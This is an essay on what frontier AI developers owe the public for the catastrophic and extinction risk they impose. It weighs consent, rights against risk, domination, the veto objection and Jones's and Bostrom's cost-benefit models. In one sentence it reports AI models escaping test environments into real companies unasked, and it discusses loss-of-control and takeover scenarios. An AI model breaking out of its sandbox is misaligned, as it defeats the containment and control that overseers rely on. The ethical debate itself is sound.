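# What AI developers owe the people they put at risk: consent, justification and public authority

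## The risk, the people exposed to it and the question of justification

A handful of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the world's most capable AI models. These frontier developers are working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people can do, and some are working towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all of it. Many of their leaders and researchers say the technology could kill everyone or leave people permanently without control of their own future. The public has not agreed to this risk. What the companies owe the people they expose to it is partly a question in moral philosophy, about when one person may endanger another, and partly one in political theory, about who may decide such things for a whole population.

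The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, approaches the question through an imagined taxi ride. A passenger is travelling with two close relatives when the bridge ahead starts to lift for a ship. The impatient driver asks whether to try jumping the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills all four people in the car. Any sane passenger would decline. Häggström then turns to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who at the time of writing was about to decide whether to release GPT-5.

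The two choices differ in three ways, and Häggström thinks each difference makes Altman's duty of restraint stricter than the driver's. The passenger knows the odds, while nobody has a reliable probability of catastrophe for a new AI model. The stakes are far greater with AI, since all eight billion people alive could die. And the driver asked permission, whereas Altman has asked very few of those people, perhaps none.

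The developer's failure to ask permission does count against it. The other two differences are less one-sided than Häggström makes them. Unknown odds are a reason for restraint only if the chance of harm might be substantial, which some computer scientists deny. Larger stakes include larger benefits, and a driver who could cure a disease by jumping the bridge would be offering the passengers more than five minutes. On the odds, Häggström replies that the burden of proof lies with developers, who should show convincingly that a model's risk is small before they deploy it.

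### What people inside the companies say

The best-known estimate comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Häggström traces it to a 2023 interview in which Amodei put the risk at 10 to 25%. In September 2025, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), Amodei gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go really, really well. These estimates do not necessarily refer to extinction. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people who quote such numbers mean the death of every human being, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Here, "catastrophic risk" means a chance of mass death or of people permanently losing control of their future.

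A researcher's resignation brought these estimates to a much larger public. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, 27, who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports his claim that the people building AI sincerely think it might wipe out humanity by the end of the decade, and that many executives tone this down for the press. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend), replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Marks, another team leader at Anthropic,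 wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, possibly in the next few years, and that senior employees are generally more worried than junior ones.

Coxon's case does not fit well with critics' suspicion that the companies talk up the danger to raise their valuations. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an interview with him, reports that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still held equity in OpenAI. He had worked at Anthropic for only four months and said he had not seen it compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about what racing would lead it to do later. Hubinger and Marks are better placed than Coxon to know what Anthropic's staff believe, and an admission that the company has no plan for superintelligence is unlikely to raise its valuation.

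All of these figures are judgements, because there are no past extinctions by AI to count in the way that road deaths can be counted. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI research, has put the risk at 10 to 20%, yet he told CNN that people who offer such numbers are "just giving you their gut feeling". The wide spread of estimates supports his view. Axios reports that Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, puts the risk at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, another prominent researcher, thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) cites a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers in which the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, considers complete extinction too improbable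 to be worth discussing, though he thinks AI-caused disasters such as attacks on critical infrastructure deserve debate.

The speakers are also talking mainly about systems that do not exist yet. Hubinger stressed that the risk from current models is low, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. His concern is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build ever more capable successors until one is superintelligent. The International AI Safety Report for 2026 likewise judged present systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control. But Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.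 Marks could also point to models from more than one developer that had already hacked their way out of test environments and into real companies, though nobody had asked them to.

Readers who think the risk is close to zero can still ask the companies to justify their work. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport, a computer scientist, doubts that AI agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own. He still condemns the developers, partly because unsupervised agents can do great harm without being superintelligent, and partly because the developers' own staff describe the work as possibly lethal and carry on. A company whose leaders believe there is a 10% chance of catastrophe has to justify its work at that level of risk and can't rely on sceptics' lower estimates.

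### Why driving is a poor guide

Risk imposition means acting so that other people face a chance of harm they did not choose. Everyone does it daily. Häggström notes that even crossing a street has a tiny chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe, and recalls the wrong turns and chance meetings in Sarajevo in 1914 that led to the First World War. A rule against imposing any risk without permission would forbid almost everything. Driving is a familiar example of a risk that people accept without being asked. Drivers do not ask the pedestrians along their route for permission, and few people think this wrongs the pedestrians. But the risks of driving are small, mutual, regulated and insured, and AI compares badly in all four respects.

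The first difference between the risks from driving and from advanced AI is size. The World Health Organization puts road deaths at about 1.2 million a year, or roughly one person in 7,000. That is about 0.15% of humanity over a decade, while Hubinger's figure for a decade is more than 10%, some seventy times as high. Road deaths also result from hundreds of millions of people driving, so any one driver poses a tiny danger to any one pedestrian, whereas a few companies would account for most of the danger from advanced AI. And road deaths happen separately, leaving families and a society behind, while the event Hubinger describes leaves nobody. Someone who shares Lambert's view of extinction will reject this part of the comparison, but not the remaining three points, which do not depend on the exact number.

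Driving is mutual in that most people whom cars endanger also drive, ride in cars or depend on goods that lorries deliver. They impose roughly the kind of risk they bear and get roughly the same benefit. By contrast, nothing a farmer in Malawi does exposes Anthropic's staff to a danger comparable to the one they impose on the farmer. The staff would also die in an extinction, which gives them a motive for care but gives the farmer nothing in return for bearing the risk. AI's benefits do reach many people outside the companies, which is the best reason for finding some mutuality in its development, but the largest financial gains go to others. Nolan reported in September 2026 that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion.

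Drivers need licences, their cars must meet standards, and legislatures that answer to pedestrians set the speed limits. Governments also have some power over AI. In June 2026 the White House invoked national security authority to force two Anthropic models offline worldwide, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Yet developers write many of the working rules on catastrophic risk themselves, in safety frameworks that say which dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them. Unlike drivers, who can't change the speed limit, developers can rewrite their own frameworks, and The Next Web reports that Anthropic abandoned a unilateral commitment in its policy in February 2026. People in the industry see this gap too, and in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a statement, which Clark reproduces,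 asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development.

The comparison with driving fails completely on insurance. Many countries require drivers to carry liability cover so that injured pedestrians and bereaved families receive some compensation. After an extinction, nobody would be left to pay or receive it. Even a much smaller disaster would exceed what any developer could pay. If AI killed 1% of humanity, about 80 million people, a company that somehow kept a value of $2 trillion and sold everything it owned could pay $25,000 for each death.

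So driving shows that a person may sometimes impose a risk on others without asking them. It does not justify the risks that AI developers impose, because the features that make driving tolerable are mostly missing in the case of AI. The developers' conduct might still be defensible, but it would need a different justification.

### What it means to justify a risk to someone

Informed consent is agreement given freely by someone who understands the risk and could refuse, like the taxi passenger who knows the odds and is free to get out but says yes. Medicine applies this standard to patients. Häggström doubts that it can apply to a technology that affects everyone, since giving each person a veto would in effect prohibit the project. If a developer cannot obtain this kind of consent, the natural fallback is to offer reasons. But "justify" has several meanings, and a company can justify its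 work well in one sense without doing so in the others.

Marks says that developers continue developing AI because of commercial incentives and because they believe they are racing against less responsible rivals. This may accurately describe their motives, but Häggström, who offers a similar list, warns that explaining behaviour does not automatically excuse it.

Or it may try to show that the choice is best overall. Suppose the taxi is also carrying medicine, and arriving five minutes earlier is certain to save a patient's life. If four people each face a 1% risk of death, the expected number of deaths is 0.04, against one life saved, so by this calculation the driver should jump.

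Suppose now that the driver jumps without asking, and the car lands safely. The passenger can accept the arithmetic and still want to know why her family had to bear the risk for a stranger. Answering her would require a justification to a person, meaning reasons that she could not reasonably reject. There may be such a reason, since she too might need urgent medicine some day and want drivers to take such chances for her. But that reason concerns her own position and is not part of the sum of expected deaths.

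Disclosing a risk is less than obtaining consent, justifying the risk or having public authority to impose it. When Coxon resigned, an Anthropic spokesperson told City AM that the company had "always been transparent" about AI's benefits and risks. Transparency informs people about a risk but doesn't give them a reason for being exposed to it.

A justification also needs an addressee, the person or body to whom it is owed and given. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is an early example of getting this wrong. Three of its physicists examined whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Their report, dated 1946, found this very unlikely but called further work "highly desirable". The project had already exploded its first bomb in July 1945. The physicists gave what reassurance they could to colleagues and superiors, but the rest of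 humanity, who faced the same risk, was told nothing. Anthropic's recent share prospectus is addressed to investors, though most of the people at risk will never own a share.

Legitimacy means having the right to make a decision for others, whether or not the decision is correct. Coxon's complaint was partly about legitimacy. As The Next Web summarises it, private companies should not be deciding alone to develop such capabilities. A developer could be right about the risk and the benefits and still have no answer to that objection.

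This leaves three questions about what frontier developers owe: what a justification must contain, who must receive it, and whether a justification that meets both requirements can replace the consent that nobody has given. There are five competing views on these questions.

- Exposing people to a catastrophic risk without their consent wrongs them, even if the harm never comes.
- Large enough benefits, weighed against the probability and size of the harm, justify the risk.
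- The risk is permissible only if the developer can justify it to each person who bears it, whatever the total of benefits.
- Only a public decision, made by a fair procedure on behalf of the people at risk, can authorise it.
- A careful developer may go ahead because someone less careful would otherwise build the same technology.

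## The view that exposing people without their consent wrongs them

Philosophers who defend a right not to be put at risk by others often start with a case in which nobody gets hurt. A man points a revolver at a sleeping friend and pulls the trigger for amusement. The gun does not fire, and the friend never learns of it. Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022), in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, treat this as a standard example of what Judith Thomson called a "pure risk", one that never turns into harm. Most people think the man has wronged his friend, and injury cannot explain why, because the friend was not injured.

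With one bullet in six chambers, the friend's chance of dying was about 17%, within the 10 to 25% range that Amodei gave for AI in 2023. The developers have far better motives than the man with the revolver, but it is not obvious that this helps their case. If the man had been playing for a large bet and meant to give his friend half the winnings, he would still have needed to wake him up and ask. A right limits what others may do to a person even when doing it would produce more good overall. If people have a right not to face a serious risk of death without agreeing to it, then developers are wronging them now, even if AGI later arrives safely and makes everyone richer.

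### Nozick's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick based *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) on individual rights, and in its fourth chapter he raised a problem about how those rights apply to risk. If killing someone violates their rights, how small a chance of killing them also violates their rights? Hansson's *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004) takes up this question and finds that neither of the obvious answers works.

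One version of this view treats any chance of harm as a violation of rights, which would outlaw driving and nearly everything else. Another sets a threshold, so that a 10% chance of killing someone violates their rights and a one-in-a-billion chance does not. Nozick objects that the rights tradition recognises no such lower limit for harms that are certain, since in that tradition "stealing a penny or a pin or anything from someone violates his rights". A theory that counts even the smallest theft as a violation cannot easily explain why a driver may expose someone to a very small risk. Hansson allows that a small chance of a large harm may differ morally from a small harm, but he argues that nothing in the idea of a right determines which chances are tolerable. Regulators and risk analysts propose limits for lethal risks, most often 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million and hardly ever above 1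 in 10,000, but these limits reflect what people put up with.

*A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) examines both the threshold and another possible solution, letting people infringe rights if they pay compensation. It finds serious practical difficulties with both and concludes that, without a good account of the threshold, the problem of paralysis "seems fatal" to a right against risk. In any case, people could not be compensated for extinction.

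Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, suggests that the trouble lies in measuring risk only by probability. Risk can also be measured by how abnormal circumstances would have to be for the harm to happen. When a careful driver kills a pedestrian, something has usually gone wrong that needs explaining, such as a brake failure, whereas a revolver going off in Russian roulette needs no such explanation, even if it has a million chambers. This gives a reason to treat the driver and the gunman differently without choosing a probability threshold. How this applies to AI is less clear, because nobody knows what the normal course of events is for a superintelligence. But Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning one suggests that a disaster would not require a freak accident.

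How much Nozick's problem helps developers depends on how high they think the risk is. A 10% chance of death is a thousand times the highest limit that Hansson finds in common use, and someone can know that 10% is too high without knowing exactly where the limit should be. The problem matters more for a developer who thinks the chance is one in a million.

Häggström points out that a 2% limit on the extinction risk from each new model would be no protection, because every company could reach that limit again with every release. If each release carried a 2% chance of extinction, humanity would be more likely dead than alive after 35 of them. A right against risk would have to cover the whole course of development, which no single company controls.

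### The power to expose others at will

In December 2018, residents of Chandler, Arizona, slashed the tyres of self-driving taxis that Google was testing on their streets. One of the cars had nearly hit the ten-year-old son of Mr O'Polka, who told a reporter that he did not want "to be their real-world mistake". His wife complained that the company had never asked them. Maheshwari and Nyholm compare this with a case from March 2020 in which contractors sent cleaners into Amazon's San Francisco offices without telling them that people infected with the coronavirus had been working there, while Amazon went to great lengths to inform and protect its technology and finance staff.

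Maheshwari and Nyholm argue that the residents and the cleaners were objecting to domination. The idea comes from republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy, and their version draws on Philip Pettit. On this view, people are unfree whenever someone else has unchecked power to interfere with their choices, even if that person never uses it. The usual example is an enslaved man whose kind master lets him do as he likes. The man is still unfree because his master could change his mind at any time.

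People who hold this kind of power can use it at will, simply because they want to. They can also use it with impunity, facing no significant penalty and not having to justify themselves to their victims or anyone else. Companies moved their tests to Arizona to avoid California's stricter safety rules, and no law required anyone to consult Arizona's residents. Maheshwari and Nyholm conclude that exposing people to risk under such conditions wrongs them whether or not a car ever hits anyone.

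Maheshwari and Nyholm's argument applies to AI developers fairly well, though not perfectly. They judge how much people depend on a risk-imposer partly by how hard it would be to leave. A cleaner could quit, though with great difficulty, and the O'Polkas could have moved house, but nobody can move away from a superintelligence. Developers do not act entirely at will, however. The White House was able to force two Anthropic models offline in June 2026, so it has some control over the company, although people outside the United States have no share in that control. If AI caused human extinction, those responsible would have impunity because no court would remain to punish them.

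Maheshwari and Nyholm's argument is harder for sceptics about AI risk to dismiss than an appeal to Nozick's rights. A sceptic who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million can answer the appeal to rights by saying that the risk falls below any sensible threshold. That reply doesn't answer Maheshwari and Nyholm, because they object to uncontrolled power over others, which a master has over a slave even if he is very unlikely to use his whip. The sceptic has to show either that developers have no real power to endanger people or that somebody else adequately controls how they use it.

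Critics can reply that the argument rules out too much, since a person throwing a frisbee in a park also exposes strangers to a slight risk at will. Maheshwari and Nyholm answer that domination always counts against imposing a risk, but the benefits of frisbee or driving can outweigh it. Elsewhere in the paper, they write that a risk which establishes a dominating relationship is likely to be impermissible whatever its benefits. These claims are hard to reconcile, and the difference matters for a developer who hopes to cure cancer. Maheshwari and Nyholm think the benefits did not outweigh the residents' complaint in Chandler, but they offer no general test.

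Maheshwari and Nyholm also consider whether the real wrong in the cleaners' case was the power that employers already had over them, with the risk only a symptom of it. That may be partly true of the cleaners, but it cannot be true of a farmer in Malawi, because Anthropic had no power over the farmer until it began work on something that might kill them. Pettit's account of freedom doesn't cover babies, because it concerns relations between adults. They accept that endangering a baby must be wrong for some other reason, such as a failure of care.

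Maheshwari and Nyholm propose giving those at risk a role in the decision, with a real chance to contest it and to hold the risk-imposers to account. Money would not be enough, since a person can be paid and remain just as dependent. But a role in a decision is much less than a right to refuse. A public body with the power to stop dangerous AI projects would reduce the developers' domination even if millions of people disagreed with its decisions. Maheshwari and Nyholm therefore give a strong reason for putting developers under control and a weaker one for asking each person's permission.

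### The conditions of informed consent

The most developed practice of asking permission is in medicine. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* observes, the requirement lets a single patient with no expertise veto a treatment that many expert doctors favour. Consent normally has to meet four conditions:

- Disclosure: the doctor tells the patient what the treatment involves, what its risks are and what the alternatives would be.
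- Understanding: the patient grasps what the doctor has said.
- Voluntariness: the patient agrees without coercion or manipulation.
- Freedom to refuse: if the patient says no, the treatment does not happen.

AI developers disclose the danger to some extent, since their leaders estimate it as a percentage in interviews. But a surgeon who discussed an operation's death rate with journalists and never mentioned it to the patient would not have made the disclosure that consent requires. Disclosure must also cover the alternatives, which for AI would include building useful specialised systems and not building AGI.

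The AI safety scientist Yampolskiy argues that nobody can give informed consent to a system whose behaviour nobody can predict. In the magazine Nautilus, he and a co-author write that to control a superintelligence, people would need to be able to explain its choices, predict them, and verify the explanations and predictions. People cannot do this reliably even for today's AI systems, which are "black boxes". It would be harder for a far more intelligent system, since anyone who could foresee all of its decisions would have to be as intelligent as it was. So even an honest developer could not tell the public what they would be agreeing to.

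If the argument is only that a superintelligence is unpredictable, it sets too high a standard for consent. Volunteers in the first human trial of a drug don't know what it will do to them, and neither do the doctors, but the volunteers can consent if they understand that the effects are unknown. People can also foresee where a more intelligent agent will end up without foreseeing its steps. A beginner playing a chess grandmaster can't guess the moves but knows who will win. The drug trial is acceptable because volunteers risk mainly their own health and can drop out. Yampolskiy's claim that nobody could control a superintelligence is therefore more important, because if it is true, nobody could drop out either. Alignment researchers are trying to prove him wrong but have not yet done so.

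AI development most plainly fails the condition that people be free to refuse. A patient who declines an operation doesn't have it, but a person who declines AI can only avoid using chatbots and would die in the same catastrophe as everyone who uses them. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (2026) complains that people living inside the AI companies' ecosystems have "no exit and no voice". The article is about who writes the rules for these systems, and it says that better design could let users leave, though such a design would not let anyone escape an extinction.

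In *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, Torres (2026) accused AI companies of deploying extremely dangerous technologies without the people's consent while claiming to respect democracy. This description is hard to dispute, since no frontier developer has asked the public for consent and waited for an answer. Whether it amounts to tyranny depends on whether the companies could have obtained consent.

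### Whether using AI counts as consent

Some defenders of AI companies say the public has already consented by using their products. ChatGPT had 100 million active users within two months of its launch, and nobody forced them to sign up. Sigal Samuel, a reporter at Vox, rejects this argument for three reasons in *Objection 1* (2024).

Many users know little about the downsides of AI. Samuel gives the example of its energy consumption, which had led companies such as Google and Microsoft to renege on their climate pledges. Many users are also under pressure to use it. Samuel would rather not be on X but stays because journalists are expected to be there, and workers may similarly adopt AI for fear of falling behind colleagues who use it. This pressure is milder than coercion, and plenty of people use chatbots because they like them, so it weakens the defenders' argument but doesn't refute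 it.

Samuel's third reason is better. Agreeing to use a product is different from agreeing to the risky project that its sales fund. Someone may like a tool that translates letters or corrects code and still not want anyone to build a machine that outperforms humans at everything. Samuel cites polling in which most Americans said they did not want AGI.

Even if all three of Samuel's reasons failed, consent by use would cover only the users. A company's terms of service are an agreement between the company and its customer, and neither can consent to risks on behalf of anyone else. If AI kills everyone, the dead will include people who never used it. Similarly, the passengers in Häggström's taxi could not agree to jump the bridge on behalf of the crew of the ship below, even if they agreed to it for themselves.

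### The veto objection

The main objection to this view is that nobody running a large project could get consent from everyone it puts at risk, the way doctors get it from their patients. Hansson has raised this objection about engineering in general.

1. Informed consent includes the right to refuse, and a refusal has to spare the person who makes it.
2. Many risks cannot spare one person at a time. A dam above a town endangers everyone below it or nobody.
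3. For projects of this kind, one person's refusal therefore has to stop the project, which gives everyone affected a veto.
4. In a large enough group, somebody will refuse. If only one person in a million objected to a new railway, a city of ten million would contain about ten objectors, and any of them could stop it.
5. A requirement of informed consent would therefore forbid almost every large project, including many that would benefit the objectors themselves.
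6. Letting a majority decide would avoid this result, but then the minority would face the risk against their will. As Häggström quotes Hansson, any such arrangement "leaves individuals without the right to opt out", and so it is not informed consent.

People could also use their vetoes to block one another's activities. In Hansson's example, one neighbour could forbid another to drive, and the second could forbid the first to heat a house with coal. Such vetoes would create "a society of stalemates". Doing nothing is often risky too. If a single objector can block a vaccine factory, other people may die of the disease the vaccine would have prevented.

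Hansson has two further objections to applying the medical model to engineering. Companies often can't tell precisely who is affected, and the model asks people to accept or reject a finished proposal when they should help shape the alternatives. If the danger is human extinction, it is easy to identify the people affected, at least among those already alive. But the objection about finished proposals applies fully to AI. A vote for or against superintelligence would not let Samuel's readers who want better medical software and no AGI express that preference.

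Defenders of consent might welcome giving everyone a veto over AGI, and that position is consistent if it applies to AGI alone. The objection works because the same principle would also stop dams, railways and vaccine factories, which few of its defenders want to give up. Häggström accepts the objection, citing Pak-Hang Wong's work on geoengineering among other sources, but he does not conclude that the companies may go ahead. He thinks they need democratic consent from the population as a whole, rather than each person's agreement.

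### Limiting the veto

The view could be revised to keep the veto for large risks and drop it for small ones. This fits how people behave, since hardly anyone expects to be asked before a neighbour drives to work. Nozick would ask where the line falls. Road traffic kills about one person in 7,000 a year, so a limit of 1 in 10,000 would give every pedestrian a veto over driving, unless the limit applied to each driver separately. If it did, AI companies could ask for the same treatment and divide their work into steps that are each small enough to fall below the limit.

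A better version might reserve the veto for grave risks of irreversible harm that come mainly from a few identifiable actors. It would then cover AGI, on its developers' own estimates of the risk, but not driving. But even this version gives the wrong answer in an emergency. Suppose an asteroid has a 50% chance of destroying the Earth, and the only way to deflect it has a 1% chance of causing a collision that would not otherwise have happened. One stubborn person should not be able to forbid the attempt. Some developers believe that AI would protect humanity from other dangers in a similar way, and if they were right, an absolute veto would be hard to defend.

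The philosopher Jukka Varelius, whose discussion of consent Häggström also cites, would keep the individual veto for some collective decisions. For others, he would give people a say in proportion to the interest they have at stake. A landowner should not be able to block the use of a field that means nothing to them if other people need it to survive, whereas someone whose life depends on the decision should have a large say. Applied to AI, this would give the farmer in Malawi and the chief executive of OpenAI equal power on the question of extinction, since each has one life to lose, and an investor's hope of profit would add little. Varelius regards this proportional say as a form of collective informed consent. Hansson could reply that people who were outvoted would still face the risk. The disagreement is partly about the word "consent", but it is also substantive, because an outvoted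 farmer would have had a fair say without agreeing to the risk.

### Hansson's fair exchange of risk

In his own proposal, Hansson assumes that everyone has a right not to face risks from other people's actions, but he does not give each person a veto. He asks when something else overrides the right, a question he calls the exemption problem, and tries out five rules for when exposing a person to a risk is acceptable.

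1. Somebody's benefits outweigh the risk. This would let a factory pollute its neighbourhood for the profit of people who live elsewhere.
2. The benefits to the person at risk outweigh it. This would stop nearly all traffic, because a resident of Stockholm gains nothing from most strangers' journeys.
3. Several people face the same risk as part of a system, and the person gains from that system overall. Driving passes, but only like can be exchanged for like. People who live beside one factory and buy from another could not trade the smoke they breathe for the goods they use.
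4. The person gains overall from a social system of risk-taking. Now people can exchange different kinds of risk. But the rule also permits a society in which a lower class does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society.
5. The system works to the person's advantage and is also equitable, so that the person gets a fair share of the benefits.

Hansson provisionally accepts the fifth rule. Under this rule, whoever wants to impose a risk must give sufficient reasons why a particular person, whom he calls Ms Smith, should face it. Showing that total benefits exceed total risks is not enough.

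AI development has some features of a fair exchange. People who will never work at Anthropic may one day take a medicine that its models helped to discover. But to satisfy Hansson, the farmer in Malawi would have to gain enough to make up for the danger and receive a fair share of what AI produces, and no developer has shown that either will happen. Extinction would also end the exchange. A person who breathes one factory's smoke can benefit from another factory for decades, but people killed in an AI catastrophe could not be repaid later.

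Hansson's rule avoids a society of stalemates by making agreement unnecessary. If the system is fair and works to Ms Smith's advantage, others may expose her to its risks over her objections. But the rule leaves open who judges whether the system is fair. If Anthropic or OpenAI decides that she comes out ahead, she is still in the position of the kind master's slave. Maheshwari and Nyholm would therefore add to Hansson's rule the condition that the system must not involve domination. A developer cannot meet that condition by giving its own assurance that the terms are fair.

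## The view that large enough benefits justify the risk

About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from disease and old age. People who defend AI development by its benefits think these deaths should be weighed against the risk, because a superintelligence that did what its developers intended might prevent most of them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a worldwide ban on building superintelligence in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) replies that everyone now alive will also die if nobody builds it, most of them within a few decades.

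A 10% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths, and ordinary causes kill that many people in about 13 years. If a superintelligence would end those ordinary deaths, delaying it by 20 years to avoid a 10% risk of extinction would lead to more expected deaths than it prevented.

On this view, Häggström's taxi passenger was right to refuse the jump, but only because five minutes is too small a benefit to justify a 1% chance of death. If the expected benefits are greater than the expected harm, a developer may impose a risk on people without asking them, though it is hard to say how much benefit is enough.

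### Jones's model of growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) asks how long a society should run an AI that makes people richer but might kill everyone. In his simplest model, each year of running the AI raises consumption per person by 10% and carries a 1% chance of extinction. When society switches the AI off, the risk ends and consumption stays at the level it has reached.

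To weigh money against survival, Jones needs a dollar value for a year of life. A typical American figure is about $250,000. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. Jones calls this ratio v.

At first, the gain from another year of AI exceeds the expected loss. The year adds 10% to consumption (g) and carries a 1% chance (δ) of losing life, which is worth six times consumption (v), so the expected loss is 6% of consumption. But v rises as people get richer, because they have less use for extra money and more to lose by dying. Society should stop using AI once v reaches g/δ, which is 10 here, since after that the expected loss is greater than the gain.

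How soon v reaches 10 depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. Jones first assumes logarithmic utility, under which every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing, whether it takes them from $20,000 to $40,000 or from $20 million to $40 million. In that case v rises by g for every year the AI runs, and the best time to stop is:

T = 1/δ − v/g = 1/0.01 − 6/0.10 = 100 − 60 = 40 years

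Forty years of this growth would make people about 55 times richer, but the chance of human extinction over those years would be 1 − e^(−0.4), or about one in three. In this version of the model, society should accept that risk for the extra wealth.

The result depends heavily on the assumed risk. If the annual risk is 2%, the formula gives 50 − 60, a negative number, so society should never switch the AI on. Jones says he made up both risk figures for illustration.

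The answer also changes if extra money adds less to wellbeing as people get richer than logarithmic utility assumes. Economists describe this with γ, which is 1 for logarithmic utility and higher for people who are more averse to risk. When γ is 2, wellbeing in Jones's model equals 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. A person's wellbeing is 6 today and can never reach 7, however rich they become. The value of a year of life is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57%. The AI takes about 4.5 years to produce that much growth, with a total extinction risk of about 4%.

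This ceiling on wellbeing explains most of the difference. Even infinite wealth would raise a person's wellbeing only from 6 to 7, which is worth at most a one-in-seven chance of death. In a fuller model, Jones includes the 2% annual growth people would have without AI, and the limit falls to one in fourteen. With logarithmic utility there is no ceiling, so infinite wealth would be worth any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds that unappealing and notes that many economists prefer a γ above 1.

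Ordinary growth shortens the best running time in the simpler model too. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended Jones's work by letting the economy grow at 2% a year while the AI is off. In a case almost identical to Jones's 40-year one, the best length of time to run the AI fell from 37 years to 15.

Longer lives make a much bigger difference than wealth when γ is 2 or 3. The table gives the largest one-off extinction risk worth taking in Jones's fuller model. The middle column assumes that AI also halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

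| Risk aversion (γ) | AI brings 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite wealth at once, same death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

Extra years of life are not subject to the limit on the value of money. Jones writes that they are "in the same units" as the risk of extinction. A developer who believes the risk of extinction is 10% therefore can't justify it by economic growth alone, unless people are much less averse to risk than many economists assume. The developer would also have to show that AI is likely to lengthen lives a great deal.

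### Bostrom's comparison with surgery

Yampolskiy and a co-author compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks bypass surgery for severe heart disease is a better comparison. Without surgery, the patient can expect to live for several more months, with a small but growing chance of dying each day. Surgery carries a much higher risk of immediate death but offers the prospect of many healthy years, so a sensible patient might well accept it.

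Bostrom's first model has only two options, launching superintelligence now or never. Without it, he gives people an average of 40 more years. With it, he supposes that rejuvenation medicine would hold everyone's yearly death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, which implies a life expectancy of some 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone immediately, launching raises life expectancy when:

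(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

A launch would raise average life expectancy for any risk x below about 97%, but a risk below that level may still be unacceptable for other reasons.

The 97% limit depends on generous assumptions. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would fall to 33%. The first model also treats a year of life in the distant future as equal to one lived now. If people value each year 3% less than the one before, a rate Bostrom uses in his later models, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 present years and one of 40 years about 18, so the limit is about 44%. With both the 3% discount and a gain of only 20 years, the limit is about 15%, within the 10 to 25% range that Amodei gave in 2023. The surgery argument therefore clearly succeeds at the developers' own estimates of the risk only if superintelligence would do far more for health than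 medicine has done so far.

Bostrom then considers delaying the launch while researchers make the technology safer. Each year of delay reduces the risk of catastrophe, but about one person in 40 dies during that year. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best time to launch is after 9.4 years. If it starts at 20%, the best delay is only eight months. In both cases the risk at launch would be about 19%, because below that level more people would die during another year of delay than the added safety would save.

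Bostrom's later models change the length of the wait. In the case where the risk starts at 50%, discounting future years by 3% lengthens the wait from 9.4 years to 11.3. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, the wait falls to 6.7 years. It rises to 8.4 if, in addition, extra years matter less to people who already have many. Some such changes are large, though Bostrom regards them as modest. When the risk is 50% and safety research makes no progress, the best choice in the basic model is to launch at once, but with the 3% discount it is never to launch.

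Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest once AGI exists and researchers can study the real system. He therefore favours moving quickly towards AGI and then pausing before deploying it widely, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario, AGI is already available and carries a 20% risk. The best pause is about 16 months, after which the risk would still be about 10%. In another version of the model, developers test the system repeatedly and launch sooner if it passes and later if it fails. Testing helps only if the people in charge are willing to change their plans based on the results.

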